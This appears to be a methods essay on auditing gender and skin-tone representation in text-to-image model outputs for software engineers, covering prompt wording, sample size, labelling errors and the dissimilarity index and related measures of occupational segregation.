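Balestri corrected the colours for lighting before measuring them, and found that two models' faces can get nearly the same racial labels but differ in skin tone. DeepFace labelled 95.9% of Gemini's faces and 96.9% of GPT's as White, but Gemini's faces were darker on average for every prompt. For "a person" the difference was more than 1.6 shades on the Monk scale. Nearly 90% of GPT's faces fell into the two lightest Fitzpatrick types, while many of Gemini's fell into the third and fourth. Make-up may explain some of the difference, since Gemini generated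 mostly women, often with blusher, which changes the measured colour.

The main labour surveys in the US and Britain do not record skin tone, but a few other surveys do. Interviewers for a long-running, BLS-sponsored American study of people born between 1980 and 1984 have rated respondents' skin against a colour card. Mexico's statistical agency asked people to place themselves on an 11-shade scale in a 2016 survey of social mobility that also covered their work. Neither provides a baseline for software engineers. The American study began with about 9,000 people, all of roughly the same age, of whom perhaps a hundred would be developers. The Mexican survey covers a different workforce and is too small for such a narrow occupation.

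Converting ethnic shares into skin tones would require knowing the range of tones within each group of developers, and "Asian" alone includes people from Korea and from southern India. Nizam and Davis faced this problem with a system that rewrites prompts to reach a chosen demographic mix. For occupations, they took the mix from statistics on race but measured the resulting images by skin tone. They reported only whether the tones had shifted in the expected direction, and calculated a distance from the target only where the target was itself a distribution of skin tones. That limit seems right, because a skin-tone audit can compare two models with each other, or one model with an even spread of tones, but it can't show whether either model matches the workforce.

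### Clusters without identities

In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues tried to avoid labelling individual figures. They reasoned that an invented person has no ethnicity, but that pictures contain features viewers associate with ethnic groups. They therefore examined how pictures change when the prompt names a group, and used those changes as the basis for measurement.

The researchers first combined 17 ethnicity phrases with four gender phrases, each set including an unspecified option, to make 68 prompts of the form "Photo portrait of a [ethnicity] [gender] at work". They generated ten images per prompt with each of three models, DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion, for a total of 2,040. They used a program that answers questions about images to turn each one into a list of numbers describing the person's appearance, and a clustering algorithm to sort the images into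 24 groups by similarity. They then generated images for 146 occupations, without naming any gender or ethnicity, and recorded which group each image fell into.

Just over 40% of the occupational pictures fell into a single cluster, whose original prompts had mostly mentioned White people and men or left ethnicity and gender unspecified. The method measures this kind of concentration well, and the result is informative even without a workforce figure for comparison.

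To compare the images with BLS statistics, Luccioni and colleagues had to link clusters to ethnic groups. They selected the clusters in which "Black" was among the four most common ethnicity phrases. They then ranked the occupations by the percentage of workers who report being Black and divided them into five bands.

| Occupations, by share of Black workers | Black workers (BLS), % | Stable Diffusion 1.4, % of images | Stable Diffusion 2, % of images | DALL-E 2, % of images |
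|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 4.7 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Middle fifth | 10.5 | 7.3 | 8.1 | 3.4 |
| Highest fifth | 22.1 | 16.8 | 16.1 | 4.5 |

The differences between rows are more reliable than the percentages themselves, because every row uses the same clusters. For both versions of Stable Diffusion, the share of images in these clusters was higher for occupations with more Black workers, while for DALL-E 2 it hardly varied. The percentages are harder to interpret because the clusters also contain pictures from other prompts, so a figure of 16.8% does not mean that 16.8% of the people in the images looked Black.

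The levels also depend on the four-phrase rule. Three of the ten main clusters that Luccioni and colleagues describe meet it, and together they hold 7.7% of all the occupational images. One of them lists "Black" second, after "Southeast Asian". If the rule required "Black" to come first, that cluster would drop out and the total would fall to 4.6%.

The same cluster would also be a problem in an audit of software engineers. A third of American developers are Asian, so the auditor would also need to identify clusters for Asian figures, and this is the only one of the ten whose most common phrases include an Asian one. Under the four-phrase rule, its images would count as both Black and Asian, so the shares would overlap again, much as the Hispanic and racial percentages do in the BLS tables.

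## From generated images to a share of women or men

An auditor estimates the percentage of women in generated images by wording the prompts, deciding how many images to make, removing the unusable ones, labelling the people and adding up the labels. Each step can change the result by more than the difference between published workforce figures for American developers and programmers, which is about two percentage points.

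### 25 prompts from software engineering courses

Entezami and colleagues took 25 prompts from the lecture topics of four software engineering courses at three leading American universities, keeping only topics likely to produce pictures of people. They first told the model that it was a teaching assistant making images for lecture slides. They generated ten images per prompt with GPT Image 2 and ten with Imagen 4, or 500 in all. Two annotators labelled each figure as male, female, androgynous or not clearly visible.

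The table adds up their counts across nine categories of prompt. "Other" combines the androgynous and the hard-to-see figures.

| Model | People in the picture | Men | Women | Other | Women, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | One | 125 | 9 | 0 | 6.7 |
| GPT Image 2 | Several | 240 | 212 | 8 | 46.1 |
| Imagen 4 | One | 87 | 18 | 9 | 15.8 |
| Imagen 4 | Several | 507 | 156 | 125 | 19.8 |

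All 64 of GPT Image 2's single-person images in the "individual programming" category showed men, as did its 20 images of debugging and its ten images each of databases, testing and the use of AI. All nine women it generated appeared in its 20 images about user interfaces. This partly matches the American workforce, where most web and digital interface designers are women, but about half of software testers are women too. Imagen 4's 48 single-person images of individual programming showed 45 men, three figures labelled "other" and no women.

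The annotators also recorded skin tone. They labelled it light in 84% of GPT Image 2's single-person images and 95% of Imagen 4's. Most of GPT Image 2's group images had a mix of tones.

Entezami and colleagues support their finding of gender bias in the single-person images with chi-square tests, reporting an effect size (Cramér's V) of 0.64 for GPT Image 2 and 0.65 for Imagen 4. If V measures how much the share of men varies between prompt categories, recalculating it from their counts gives nearly the same values, 0.64 and 0.66. A model that drew 93% men in every category would then score zero, so the count of 125 men out of 134 is better evidence that men predominate.

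### Wording the prompt

Prompts that mean almost the same thing can produce very different shares of women and men. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion with "a photo with the face of" followed by one of four neutral phrases, and collected human labels for about 2,000 images. Women made up 18.6% of the faces for "an individual", 22.6% for "one person", 26.2% for "a human being" and 54.8% for "a person". An auditor who tried only one of these phrases could report either a near-even split or a severe shortage of women, depending on the phrase.

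Naming the occupation also has a large effect. The share of men was nearly 100% when Fadahunsi and colleagues asked for "a software engineer", but about 74% in Stable Diffusion 2, 80% in Stable Diffusion 3 and 86% in Stable Diffusion XL when they asked for "a person".

An auditor can also describe a job without using its title. Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, compared the prompt "an accountant" with "a person who manages finances for others as a profession", and likewise for 150 other occupations. They also prompted for groups of people in these occupations, such as a group of accountants. In all five models they tested, images from the paraphrases and group prompts, taken together, were closer to an even split between women and men than images from the job titles.

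Klassert and colleagues also used German prompts, with grammatically masculine job titles such as "Buchhalter" for accountant. More than 80% of the faces from two models looked male with these titles. For one of the models, Playground v2.5, the share had been about 70% with English titles. An audit that used the prompt "Softwareentwickler" would therefore measure the effect of German grammar along with the model's association between the job and gender.

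Other words in the prompt also affect the share of women or men. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), a comparison of six models, "corporate" led to more men and "beautiful" to more women. The wording hardly affected Qwen-Image but strongly affected FLUX.1-dev and two versions of Stable Diffusion, so a ranking of models based on one wording may not hold for another. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) gives examples in which a pink object or a child in the scene made the person more likely to be a woman.

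Sometimes the auditor does not know the final wording of the prompt. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the product's "thinking mode" can search the web, expand a basic prompt into a more detailed one and make several images from it. An audit in that mode would measure the prompt rewriting as well as the image generator, and several images from one request may have been planned as a set.

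### How many images

Suppose a model draws women in 19% of its images for some prompt, roughly their share of American software developers. If the images are independent, the chance that n of them include no women is 0.81ⁿ. The last column of the table gives the highest true share of women that would still produce an all-male set at least 5% of the time.

| Images, all of men | Chance of this if the true share of women is 19% | Highest share still compatible with it |
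|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.015 | 14% |
| 64 | 0.0000014 | 4.6% |

A set of ten images that all show men is weak evidence that a model underrepresents women, because a model that matched the workforce would produce such a set about one time in eight. This limitation applies to GPT Image 2's results for databases, testing and the use of AI, which rest on ten images each. With 64 images, the chance that all would show men falls to about one in a million.

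Small samples can also make a model look accurate. Gupta and Brown made 20 images of programmers with GPT-image-1, an earlier OpenAI model, and 80% of them showed men. The remaining 20% is very close to women's share of the workforce, but it is only four images. The 95% interval runs from about 8% to 42%, so the model's true share of women could be less than half the workforce share or twice as high.

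An auditor needs about 370 independent images to estimate a true share near 19% with a margin of error of four percentage points, and about 1,500 for a margin of two. Few audits generate that many images for one occupation. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) used 50 per profession and model, and Klassert and colleagues used four per prompt.

In *BiasIG*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) made eight images per prompt and found that one image per prompt would have given almost the same bias scores. Their scores average over thousands of prompts, so the errors from using one image largely cancel out. But for a single prompt, one image can only give a share of 0% or 100%.

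Chance also complicates comparisons between wordings. Gupta and Brown measured prompt sensitivity as the standard deviation of the percentage of men across five wordings, with 20 images for each. The average standard deviation rose from 9.6 percentage points for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 13.3 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and they concluded that newer models are more sensitive to phrasing. But if a model had a 50% chance of showing a man in each image of an occupation, independent samples of 20 would have a standard deviation of about 11 points even if the wording had no effect.

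This chance variation is largest near 50% and almost disappears near 100%. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew fewer men overall than the older versions (70%, compared with 77% for version 1.5) and came much closer to 50% in the occupations where most workers are women. Some of its higher sensitivity could therefore be noise, but the amount is hard to estimate because Gupta and Brown reused the same 20 random starting points for every wording, so their samples were not fully independent.

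### Why 64 images are not 64 tests of a model

The one-in-a-million figure applies only to the prompts used for the 64 images. It shows that these prompts, taken together, do not produce 19% women. How GPT Image 2 depicts programmers in general also depends on prompts that nobody tried, and we would learn little about those from more images made with the same prompts.

At ten images per prompt, the 64 images came from at least seven prompts. In the extreme case, all images from a given prompt would show the same gender. If 19% of all possible prompts produced women, seven prompts chosen at random would all produce men with probability 0.81⁷, or 0.23. The auditor's 64 pictures of men would then provide only seven independent observations.

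Real models fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence. Statisticians describe the similarity of results within a cluster, here the images from one prompt, by a correlation ρ between 0 and 1. With n images in total and m per prompt, the effective sample size is approximately

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ were 0.5, the 64 images would provide about as much information as 13 independent ones. An auditor with a fixed budget should therefore usually add prompts rather than generate more images per prompt.

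Images from one prompt do seem to be very similar in practice. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports tests of an image generator built into ChatGPT on prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor". On average, 21% of the individuals were women. Yet 54% of the prompts gave the same gender 20 times in a row, whereas fewer than 1% would have done so if every image had a 21% chance of showing a woman. The average combines many prompts that produce almost only men with some that produce almost only women.

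A few prompts can greatly change the share of women. Ten of the 18 women in Imagen 4's single-person images came from prompts about the use of AI. Without that category, women's share of these images falls from 15.8% to 7.7%.

### Images that auditors discard

Some generated images can't be labelled as showing a woman or a man because they contain no person or hide the person's face. In the comparison of four models, Stable Cascade produced only buildings for the prompt "an architect". Most of the astronauts wore helmets that hid their faces, so only 93 of the planned 200 images were usable.

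Auditors handle such cases differently. Fadahunsi and colleagues generated new images until their software detected a human in every one. Klassert and colleagues automatically dropped images without a visible face. Luo and colleagues reran their labelling model when it could not identify a person, and discarded the image if it kept failing. Entezami and colleagues kept unclear figures as a separate category, which lets readers see how many there were.

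Discarding images is harmless only if the discarded ones have the same mix of people as the rest. Suppose 20 of 100 images show women and a face detector rejects ten images. If all ten show women, the share of women falls to 11%. If all ten show men, it rises to 22%. Generating replacements restores the total to 100 but does not remove this bias, because the replacements must also pass the face detector. An auditor should at least report how many images were rejected for each prompt.

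### Correcting for wrong labels

Automatic labelling makes large audits affordable, but small error rates matter a great deal when one group is rare. Sensitivity is the proportion of women whom the classifier labels as women, and specificity is the proportion of men whom it labels as men. If "true" means the share that careful human annotators would find, then

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

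Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this derivation and traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978). Teo and colleagues arrived at the same correction for generated images.

Suppose a classifier mislabels 4% of women as men and 4% of men as women, and it labels 5% of the figures as women. The corrected share of women is (0.05 + 0.96 − 1) / 0.92, or about 1%. In 1,000 images, that would mean about 11 women and 989 men. The classifier would recognise nearly all the women but mislabel about 40 of the men, so around four-fifths of the figures it counted as women would be men.

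The same error rates do not bias the estimated share when the images are evenly split between women and men, since the mistakes in the two directions cancel out. Software engineers are a difficult case because so many of the people depicted are men.

Teo and colleagues tested the correction on StyleGAN2, a face generator that takes no prompt. The share of women was 64.2% by human labels. A classifier with about 97% accuracy gave 61.0%, and the correction raised this to 63.8%. They knew their classifier's error rates well, which is not true of most auditors.

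Gupta and Brown compared labels from their classifier, DeepFace, with one person's labels for 50 images, and the two agreed on 48 (96%). The 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 1% to 13%. If the classifier mislabels 1% of women and 1% of men, an observed share of 5% women corrects to about 4%. If it mislabels 5% or more of each, the corrected share is zero.

The direction of the two errors matters just as much. About three-quarters of the figures in their audit looked male, so a random sample of 50 would contain about 38 men and 12 women. With the same 96% agreement, an observed 5% share of women would again correct to zero if both errors were men labelled as women, but to 6% if both were women labelled as men.

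Error rates can also differ between occupations. DeepFace labelled all 100 of Stable Diffusion 1.5's programmers as men. If it mislabelled 4% of men in such images, the chance of that result would be below 2%. The errors in the sample of 50 probably came mostly from other kinds of image, so a correction based on the overall rate would be wrong for programmers.

Fadahunsi and colleagues checked 89 images for each model and prompt style. Their labelling program, BLIP, made no gender errors on the three sets with "software engineer" in the prompt. But almost everyone in those images was a man, so a program that labelled every image "male" would have scored nearly as well. The check therefore provides almost no information about how often BLIP mislabels women. It limits the error rate for men to about 3%, which is still more than the 2% of Stable Diffusion XL's images that BLIP labelled as women.

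Researchers who use language models to grade answers have the same problem. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) based its correction on 48 checked cases per condition. The corrected difference between two conditions was 3 percentage points, with an interval from −15 to +20.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes even less stable when the classifier is poor, because the denominator of the formula gets small. With 75% sensitivity and 75% specificity, the denominator would be 0.5, which would double any error in the numerator.

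An auditor who does use the correction should include its uncertainty in the final interval. For example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, resampled whole papers 10,000 times, randomly varied the sensitivity and specificity each time, and recalculated the corrected share. For images, an auditor could resample whole prompts, which would also account for the similarity of images from the same prompt.

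An auditor needs roughly 1,500 hand-labelled images of men to estimate a specificity of about 96% to within one percentage point. That is more than most audits generate for an occupation. If an audit covers only software engineers, it is usually easier to label every image by hand, as Entezami and colleagues did.

### Figures who are neither clearly men nor women

Human annotators can leave a figure unclassified, but many programs must label it male or female. Fadahunsi and colleagues asked BLIP whether each person was "a Male or a Female", and DeepFace also has only two gender labels. An androgynous figure then counts as a man or a woman, and the total doesn't show that the label was doubtful.

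How unclear figures are counted affects the result for Imagen 4 much more than for GPT Image 2. Nine of Imagen 4's 114 single figures were neither clearly male nor clearly female. Women made up 15.8% of all 114, but 17.1% of the 105 with a clear label. If a program had labelled all nine as women, the share would have been 23.7%. Imagen 4's share of women can therefore be below or above the 20.3% among American developers, depending on how these nine are counted.

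The range is wider for Imagen 4's groups, where 125 of 788 people had no clear label. Women make up 19.8% of everyone, 23.5% of those with a clear label, and 35.7% of everyone if all the unclear cases count as women. The 19.8% is close to the workforce share, but this is not good evidence that the model reproduces the workforce, because the result depends on how the unclear cases are counted. An auditor should publish the number of unclear cases and calculate the share both with and without them.

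### Adding up the labels

A pooled percentage depends on the mix of prompts. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, 61% of all images showed men. The figure was 93% for stereotypically male professions and 22.5% for stereotypically female ones, so a different selection of professions would have changed the overall percentage for the same models.

The share of women in a fixed set of images depends on how the images are weighted. Women were 15.8% of Imagen 4's single figures when every image counted equally, but the average is about 26% when each of the eight prompt categories with single-person images counts equally. The figures differ because 48 of the images were in the individual programming category, and none of those showed a woman, while management had two images, one of them of a woman. Neither weighting is wrong, but an auditor should choose one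 before seeing the results.

GPT Image 2's results differ most between pictures of one person and pictures of several. OpenAI's tests of its 2025 generator showed a similar difference, with women making up 21% of individuals and 44% of groups.

The subject of the picture probably explains part of the contrast for GPT Image 2, since its few group images about individual programming showed eight men, four figures of unclear gender and no women.

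Workforce figures should be compared with the single-person images. The workforce share of women is the chance that a software engineer picked at random is a woman, and a picture of one software engineer is the closest equivalent to a random pick. If a model matched the workforce, about one in five of these pictures would show a woman.

Women would also make up about 20% of the people in group images if those people were all developers and the model chose them as if at random. But a picture of an agile team or a meeting may also include managers, designers, testers and clients, and women's share differs widely between these jobs. The 27.5% figure for all computer and mathematical occupations is a more reasonable baseline for such a group, though still a rough one. The share of women in GPT Image 2's group images is well above that baseline, while their share in its single-person images is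 far below the figure for developers.

Auditors also have to count people rather than pictures. If each picture showed a random team of four from a workforce with 20.3% women, about 60% of the pictures would include at least one woman. An auditor who compared that 60% with 20.3% would wrongly report that women were overrepresented threefold.

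## The dissimilarity index

The dissimilarity index, or D, reduces a table of occupations by sex to one number between 0 and 1. It became the standard measure of segregation after Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Duncan compared the available indices in *A Methodological Analysis of Segregation Indexes* (1955). The Duncans were studying where Black and white people lived in American cities. According to Charles and Grusky, they accepted D because most large cities had segregation patterns of a similar shape. As late as 1995, nobody had rigorously checked whether occupational segregation patterns were also similar in shape.

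The formula is

D = ½ Σ |Wⱼ/W − Mⱼ/M|

Here j stands for an occupation, Wⱼ and Mⱼ are the numbers of women and men who work in it, and W and M are the numbers of women and men in all the occupations. Wⱼ/W is the share of all working women who are in occupation j. The vertical bars make every difference positive, and Σ adds them over all occupations. Many publications multiply the result by 100.

### An example with three occupations

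The table below describes an imaginary labour force with 100 people in each of three occupations.

| Occupation | Women | Men | % of all women | % of all men | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 20 | 80 | 12.5 | 57.1 | 44.6 |
| Nursing | 90 | 10 | 56.3 | 7.1 | 49.1 |
| Clerical | 50 | 50 | 31.3 | 35.7 | 4.5 |
| Total | 160 | 140 | 100 | 100 | 98.2 |

Half of 98.2 is 49.1, so D is 0.49. The formula halves the sum because the sum counts every imbalance twice. Here, women's surplus of 49.1 points in nursing equals men's combined surplus in software and clerical work.

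Kujundzic and Pieters (2025), in *Consistent Segregation Metrics*, describe a shortcut that gives the same answer. They put every occupation where women's share is above their share of the whole workforce into one group, and all the others into a second. D is the percentage of all women who work in the first group minus the percentage of all men who do. In the example, women are 160 of 300 workers, or 53.3%, and only nursing is above that level, so D is 56.3 minus 7.1. Clerical work is evenly split, but it falls in the second group because 50% is below 53.3%. D measures distance from the composition of the whole workforce, which is the same as distance from parity only if half the workforce is women.

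### Who would have to change jobs

Researchers usually read D as the share of women, or of men, who would have to change occupation for every occupation to have the same gender mix. In the example, about 79 of the 160 women (49%) would have to leave nursing, most of them for software. Alternatively, about 69 of the 140 men (also 49%) would have to become nurses.

This reading holds only if members of just one sex change occupations and the occupations can grow or shrink. If the women moved, the number of nurses would fall from 100 to about 21 and the number of software workers would rise to about 171. Lind and Colquhoun (2021), in *Analysis of gender segregation within detailed occupations and industries in Australia*, describe this as movement "without replacement" because nobody fills the jobs the movers leave.

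D is a percentage of women or of men, but it is easily misread as a percentage of all workers. Charles and Grusky call it the percentage of the labour force that must change occupations. Liepmann and Hegewisch (2025), in *Revisiting Occupational Segregation and the Valuation of Women's Work*, report a D of 46.8 for the United States and conclude that almost half of all employed women and men would have to move. The 79 women in the example are 26% of the 300 workers. In the US, where women make up about 47% of the workforce, moving 46.8% of women would involve about 22% of all workers.

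T. Karmel and M. Maclachlan proposed a variant in 1988 that does refer to all workers. It keeps the size of every occupation fixed, so anyone who leaves a job has to be replaced by someone of the other sex. In the example, about 37 women would leave nursing and 37 men would take their places, which makes 73 people before rounding, or 24% of the workforce. If N is the total number of workers, the Karmel–Maclachlan index is

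2 × (W/N) × (M/N) × D

The index cannot exceed 0.5, a value it reaches only when the workforce is half women and completely segregated. Bettio and Verashchagina (2009), in *Gender segregation in the labour market*, used the index because the EU monitored segregation with it at the time. They found a value of 25.3% for occupations across the EU. Nordic Statistics' *Gender-segregated labor market by reporting country and time* uses it as an indicator of gender equality and also interprets it as a share of the employed population.

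The drawback of the Karmel–Maclachlan index is that it can rise just because more women have jobs. If women went from 25% to 40% of a workforce and D stayed the same, the index would rise by 28%. This kind of effect explains the main result of *Occupational Sex Segregation* (Karmel and Maclachlan, 1988), which found that segregation in Australia had been increasing, contrary to earlier studies, mainly because women's share of employment was growing.

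The choice between the two indices matters less when women are close to half the workforce, because the Karmel–Maclachlan index is then almost exactly half of D. Lind and Colquhoun calculated both for Australia over three decades in which women's share of employment rose from about 40% to 46%. For detailed occupations, the two indices had a correlation of 0.94.

### When half the women leave

If every occupation in the example loses half its women and keeps all its men, D does not change. Software then has 10 women and 80 men, so women's share of it falls from 20% to 11%. But those 10 women are still 12.5% of the 80 remaining women, and the other column shares also stay the same. The Karmel–Maclachlan index falls slightly, from 24% to 23%.

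Charles and Grusky regard this property as a strength of D because it allows comparisons between countries where different proportions of women have jobs. Kujundzic and Pieters object that it holds only if the women who enter or leave work are spread across occupations in the same proportions as the women already employed. They cite Blackburn and colleagues, who in 1993 called this condition too implausible for the property to mean much.

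D also depends on what happens to the men. If men take all the jobs that the women left, software has 10 women and 90 men, nursing has 45 and 55, and clerical work has 25 and 75. D falls from 0.49 to 0.31, mainly because a quarter of all men are now nurses. Someone who looked only at D would report a large fall in segregation, although software had lost half its women.

Replacing men with women can also raise D. *Local versus overall segregation measures* (Alonso-Villar and del Río, 2008) gives an example of three occupations with 30, 50 and 20 jobs, of which women hold 2, 3 and 5. Doubling the number of women in each occupation without adding jobs changes men's distribution across the occupations but not women's, and D rises from 0.33 to 0.38. The paper uses this example to argue that researchers interested in one group should compare it with the whole workforce, rather than with another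 group, as D does.

### Which occupations, and in whose favour

D would also be 0.49 if software had 90 women and 10 men and nursing had 20 women and 80 men. The formula adds up the sizes of the differences, so D doesn't show which occupation each difference came from or which sex had the larger share. A researcher has to check the table to find out whether women are scarce in software.

For the same reason, D can change little when shifts in different occupations offset each other. Lind and Colquhoun found that it fell only from 0.574 to 0.519 between 1989 and 2019 across 468 Australian occupations. About 38% of women worked in occupations whose gender mix had moved closer to that of the workforce, and 35% in occupations whose mix had moved further away. Most of the women in the second group were in occupations where women were already over-represented.

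### Large and small occupations

An occupation's size affects how much it counts in D. If the clerical workforce in the example grew tenfold, to 500 women and 500 men, D would fall from 0.49 to 0.13. Women would still be 20% of software workers and 90% of nurses, but most people would work in an evenly split occupation.

The lower figure correctly describes a workforce in which most people have colleagues of both sexes, but it is misleading as evidence that software or nursing has become more mixed. The problem is common in comparisons over long periods or between rich and poor countries, because the shares of people working in farming, factories and services differ greatly.

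Kujundzic and Pieters give an example with two occupations. They triple the number of women, double the number of men, halve the size of one occupation and double the size of the other, and the dissimilarity index (D) falls from 0.56 to 0.33. The change in occupation sizes accounts for all of this fall, although Kujundzic and Pieters also attribute it to the change in the sex ratio. Tripling the women and doubling the men would by itself leave D at 0.56.

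An early remedy was to pretend that all occupations are equally large. Kujundzic and Pieters trace the idea to a 1965 study by Gibbs, who compared the occupations of Black and white men across the 50 US states. Gibbs assigned 1,000 workers to every occupation and kept the observed racial ratio in each. The resulting size-standardised index, as Charles and Grusky give it, is

Dₛ = ½ Σ |(Wⱼ/Tⱼ) / Σ(Wⱼ/Tⱼ) − (Mⱼ/Tⱼ) / Σ(Mⱼ/Tⱼ)|

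where Tⱼ is the total number of people in occupation j. The formula starts from women's share of each occupation and divides it by the sum of these shares over all occupations, then does the same for men. In Cohen's illustration, four million truck drivers count as one observation and a thousand blacksmiths as another.

In the three-occupation example, Dₛ is 0.49, the same as D, because all three occupations have 100 workers. Dₛ stays at 0.49 when the clerical workforce grows tenfold. With Cohen's figures for secretaries, miscellaneous managers, lawyers and truck drivers, D is 0.64 and Dₛ is 0.57. Dₛ is lower because lawyers, the smallest of the four occupations and one of the less segregated, have more weight in Dₛ than in D.

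Charles and Grusky point out, however, that Dₛ, unlike D, changes when the number of women in every occupation is multiplied by the same amount. If every occupation in the example loses half its women and keeps its men, Dₛ rises from 0.49 to 0.54. A researcher who uses Dₛ to compare countries therefore removes the effect of occupation sizes but introduces an effect of women's overall employment. Avoiding both effects requires a margin-free measure, such as one based on odds ratios. Small occupations are also a practical problem for Dₛ, since a survey may have interviewed only a few blacksmiths.

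### How finely the occupations are divided

D can rise without anyone changing jobs if statisticians divide the occupations more finely. Suppose the clerical workers in the example are 50 receptionists, 45 of them women, and 50 dispatchers, 45 of them men. Putting the two jobs in separate rows of the table raises D from 0.49 to 0.74, because the single clerical row combined a mostly female job with a mostly male one.

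Splitting an occupation raises D only if the parts fall on opposite sides of women's overall share, which is 53.3% here. The software workers could be 90 developers, 15 of them women, and 10 testers, 5 of them women. The developers are 17% women and the testers 50%, but both are below 53.3%, so D is 0.49 whether the table combines or separates them. D can therefore not reflect a large difference between related occupations even when the table lists them separately.

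In real data, D rises considerably when occupations are classified in more detail. Lind and Colquhoun calculated a D of 0.367 for Australia in 2019 with eight broad occupations and 0.519 with 468 detailed ones. Bettio and Verashchagina write that the increase tapers off after about 20 categories, but they also quote a rule of thumb from a worldwide study by Anker that seems to imply that each doubling of the number of categories adds about four percentage points. Going from 20 categories to 235 would then add about 15 points, so two values of D are hard to compare unless they use the same classification.

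Very fine categories cause another problem when the data come from a survey. An occupation with only one person in the sample always looks completely segregated. Because D adds absolute differences, such errors do not cancel out, and a small sample tends to make D too high. Liepmann and Hegewisch reduced the problem by dropping occupations with fewer than 20 sampled people in a given year, which removed 1.4% of their data.

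### Values for the United States

Liepmann and Hegewisch calculated D between women and men for every year from 1972 to 2024. They used data from the March supplement of the CPS on workers aged 25 to 64, covering an average of 294 occupations with codes harmonised over time. D fell from 67.3 to 46.8, mostly before 2000.

A method that Blau and Hendricks published in 1979 divides changes in the dissimilarity index into two parts. The composition effect comes from changes in the mix of women and men within occupations. The occupational mix effect comes from some occupations growing faster than others.

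| Year | D | Composition effect since the previous row | Occupational mix effect since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67.3 | | |
| 1980 | 61.8 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
| 1990 | 55.1 | −5.5 | −1.3 |
| 2000 | 51.8 | −2.1 | −1.2 |
| 2010 | 51.9 | −1.7 | +1.9 |
| 2020 | 48.8 | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| 2024 | 46.8 | −1.8 | −0.2 |

Between 2000 and 2010, D hardly changed. Occupations became more mixed, but employment shifted towards the more segregated ones, which cancelled the gain. Liepmann and Hegewisch suggest that the growth of care work, where most workers are women, may partly explain this.

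Cohen found a slightly different trend for the same decade, from 51.0 in 2000 to 50.1 in 2010, using about 500 occupations and only full-time, year-round workers. Cohen's 2010 figure is lower than Liepmann and Hegewisch's 51.9, even though the finer classification should have made it higher. The narrower population and the different survey probably explain this. A difference of one or two points between studies is therefore weak evidence of a difference in segregation.

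Education makes a much larger difference. In 2024, D was 38.6 among workers with a four-year college degree and 54.0 among those without one. Pew Research Center's *Among young U.S. workers without a college degree, men and women hold* reports a similar gap for young workers in 2023, with D at 41 for those with a degree and 55 for those without, across more than 430 occupations. Software developers were among the ten largest occupations for both young women and young men with degrees. A large majority of developers could still be men, because the ranking for women depends on how many women do the job, not on their share of it.

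D can also compare ethnic groups, but only two at a time. Liepmann and Hegewisch put Hispanic workers in a separate group, whatever their race, so the categories do not overlap. They compared women in each of three groups with White women.

| Groups of women compared | D in 1995 | D in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Black and White | 29.5 | 25.4 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander and White | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Hispanic and White | 31.4 | 30.6 |

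The values for men were slightly higher. By this measure, ethnic segregation is thus clearly lower than segregation between women and men, but Liepmann and Hegewisch found that it had changed little since the mid-1990s.

Sampling error probably accounts for part of the ethnic figures. The survey data contain roughly 2,000 Asian or Pacific Islander women a year, or about seven per occupation, and such small numbers inflate D.

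### Why one occupation is not enough

D is always zero when the table contains only one occupation, because that occupation accounts for 100% of the women and 100% of the men. The result is the same for 50 women and 50 men as for one woman and 99 men. An image audit that covers only software engineers therefore cannot use D to measure how far its gender split is from any baseline.

A researcher could add a second row for everyone who is not a software engineer. D is then the difference between the percentage of women and the percentage of men who work in software. In the three-occupation example, the difference is 57.1 minus 12.5, or 44.6 percentage points, so D is 0.45.

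In the 2025 CPS figures, about 0.6% of working women and 2.1% of working men in the US are software developers. The same calculation therefore gives a D of only about 0.015 for the actual workforce, divided into developers and everyone else. Developers also have little influence on D for the whole economy. If every female developer moved to another occupation, women's share of software developers would fall from 20.3% to zero, but the national D would rise by at most about 0.6 points on the 100-point scale.

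## Alternatives to the dissimilarity index

In the three-occupation example, tenfold growth in clerical work lowered D from 0.49 to 0.13, although women's shares of software, nursing and clerical jobs did not change. Sociologists disagree about whether a measure of segregation should change in such a case. The dispute is about the margins of the table, which are its row totals (the sizes of the occupations) and its column totals (the numbers of women and men in work). A margin-free measure stays the same when an occupation grows with the same mix of women and men, and when the number of women changes by the same proportion in every occupation.

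### Whether the margins should count

Grusky and Charles (1998), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Sex Segregation Methodology*, want a measure that doesn't depend on the total number of workers in each occupation or of each sex. They argue that segregation concerns the association between sex and occupation, while the totals depend on separate forces, such as employers' demand for clerks and the number of women who seek work. Researchers often ask whether those forces affect segregation, and they cannot answer that with a measure that changes automatically whenever the totals do.

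A measure that removes the effect of size also suits occupations better than neighbourhoods. Charles and Grusky point out that researchers can match occupations across countries, but can't match a census district in one city with one in another. Most of the older indices come from the study of neighbourhoods, so their inventors had less reason to remove this effect.

Elbers (2021), in *A Method for Studying Differences in Segregation Across Time and Space*, argues the opposite for a single year. If more people work in highly segregated occupations, the index should rise because the average worker experiences more segregation. A measure that ignores occupation sizes describes the average occupation and gives little information about the average worker.

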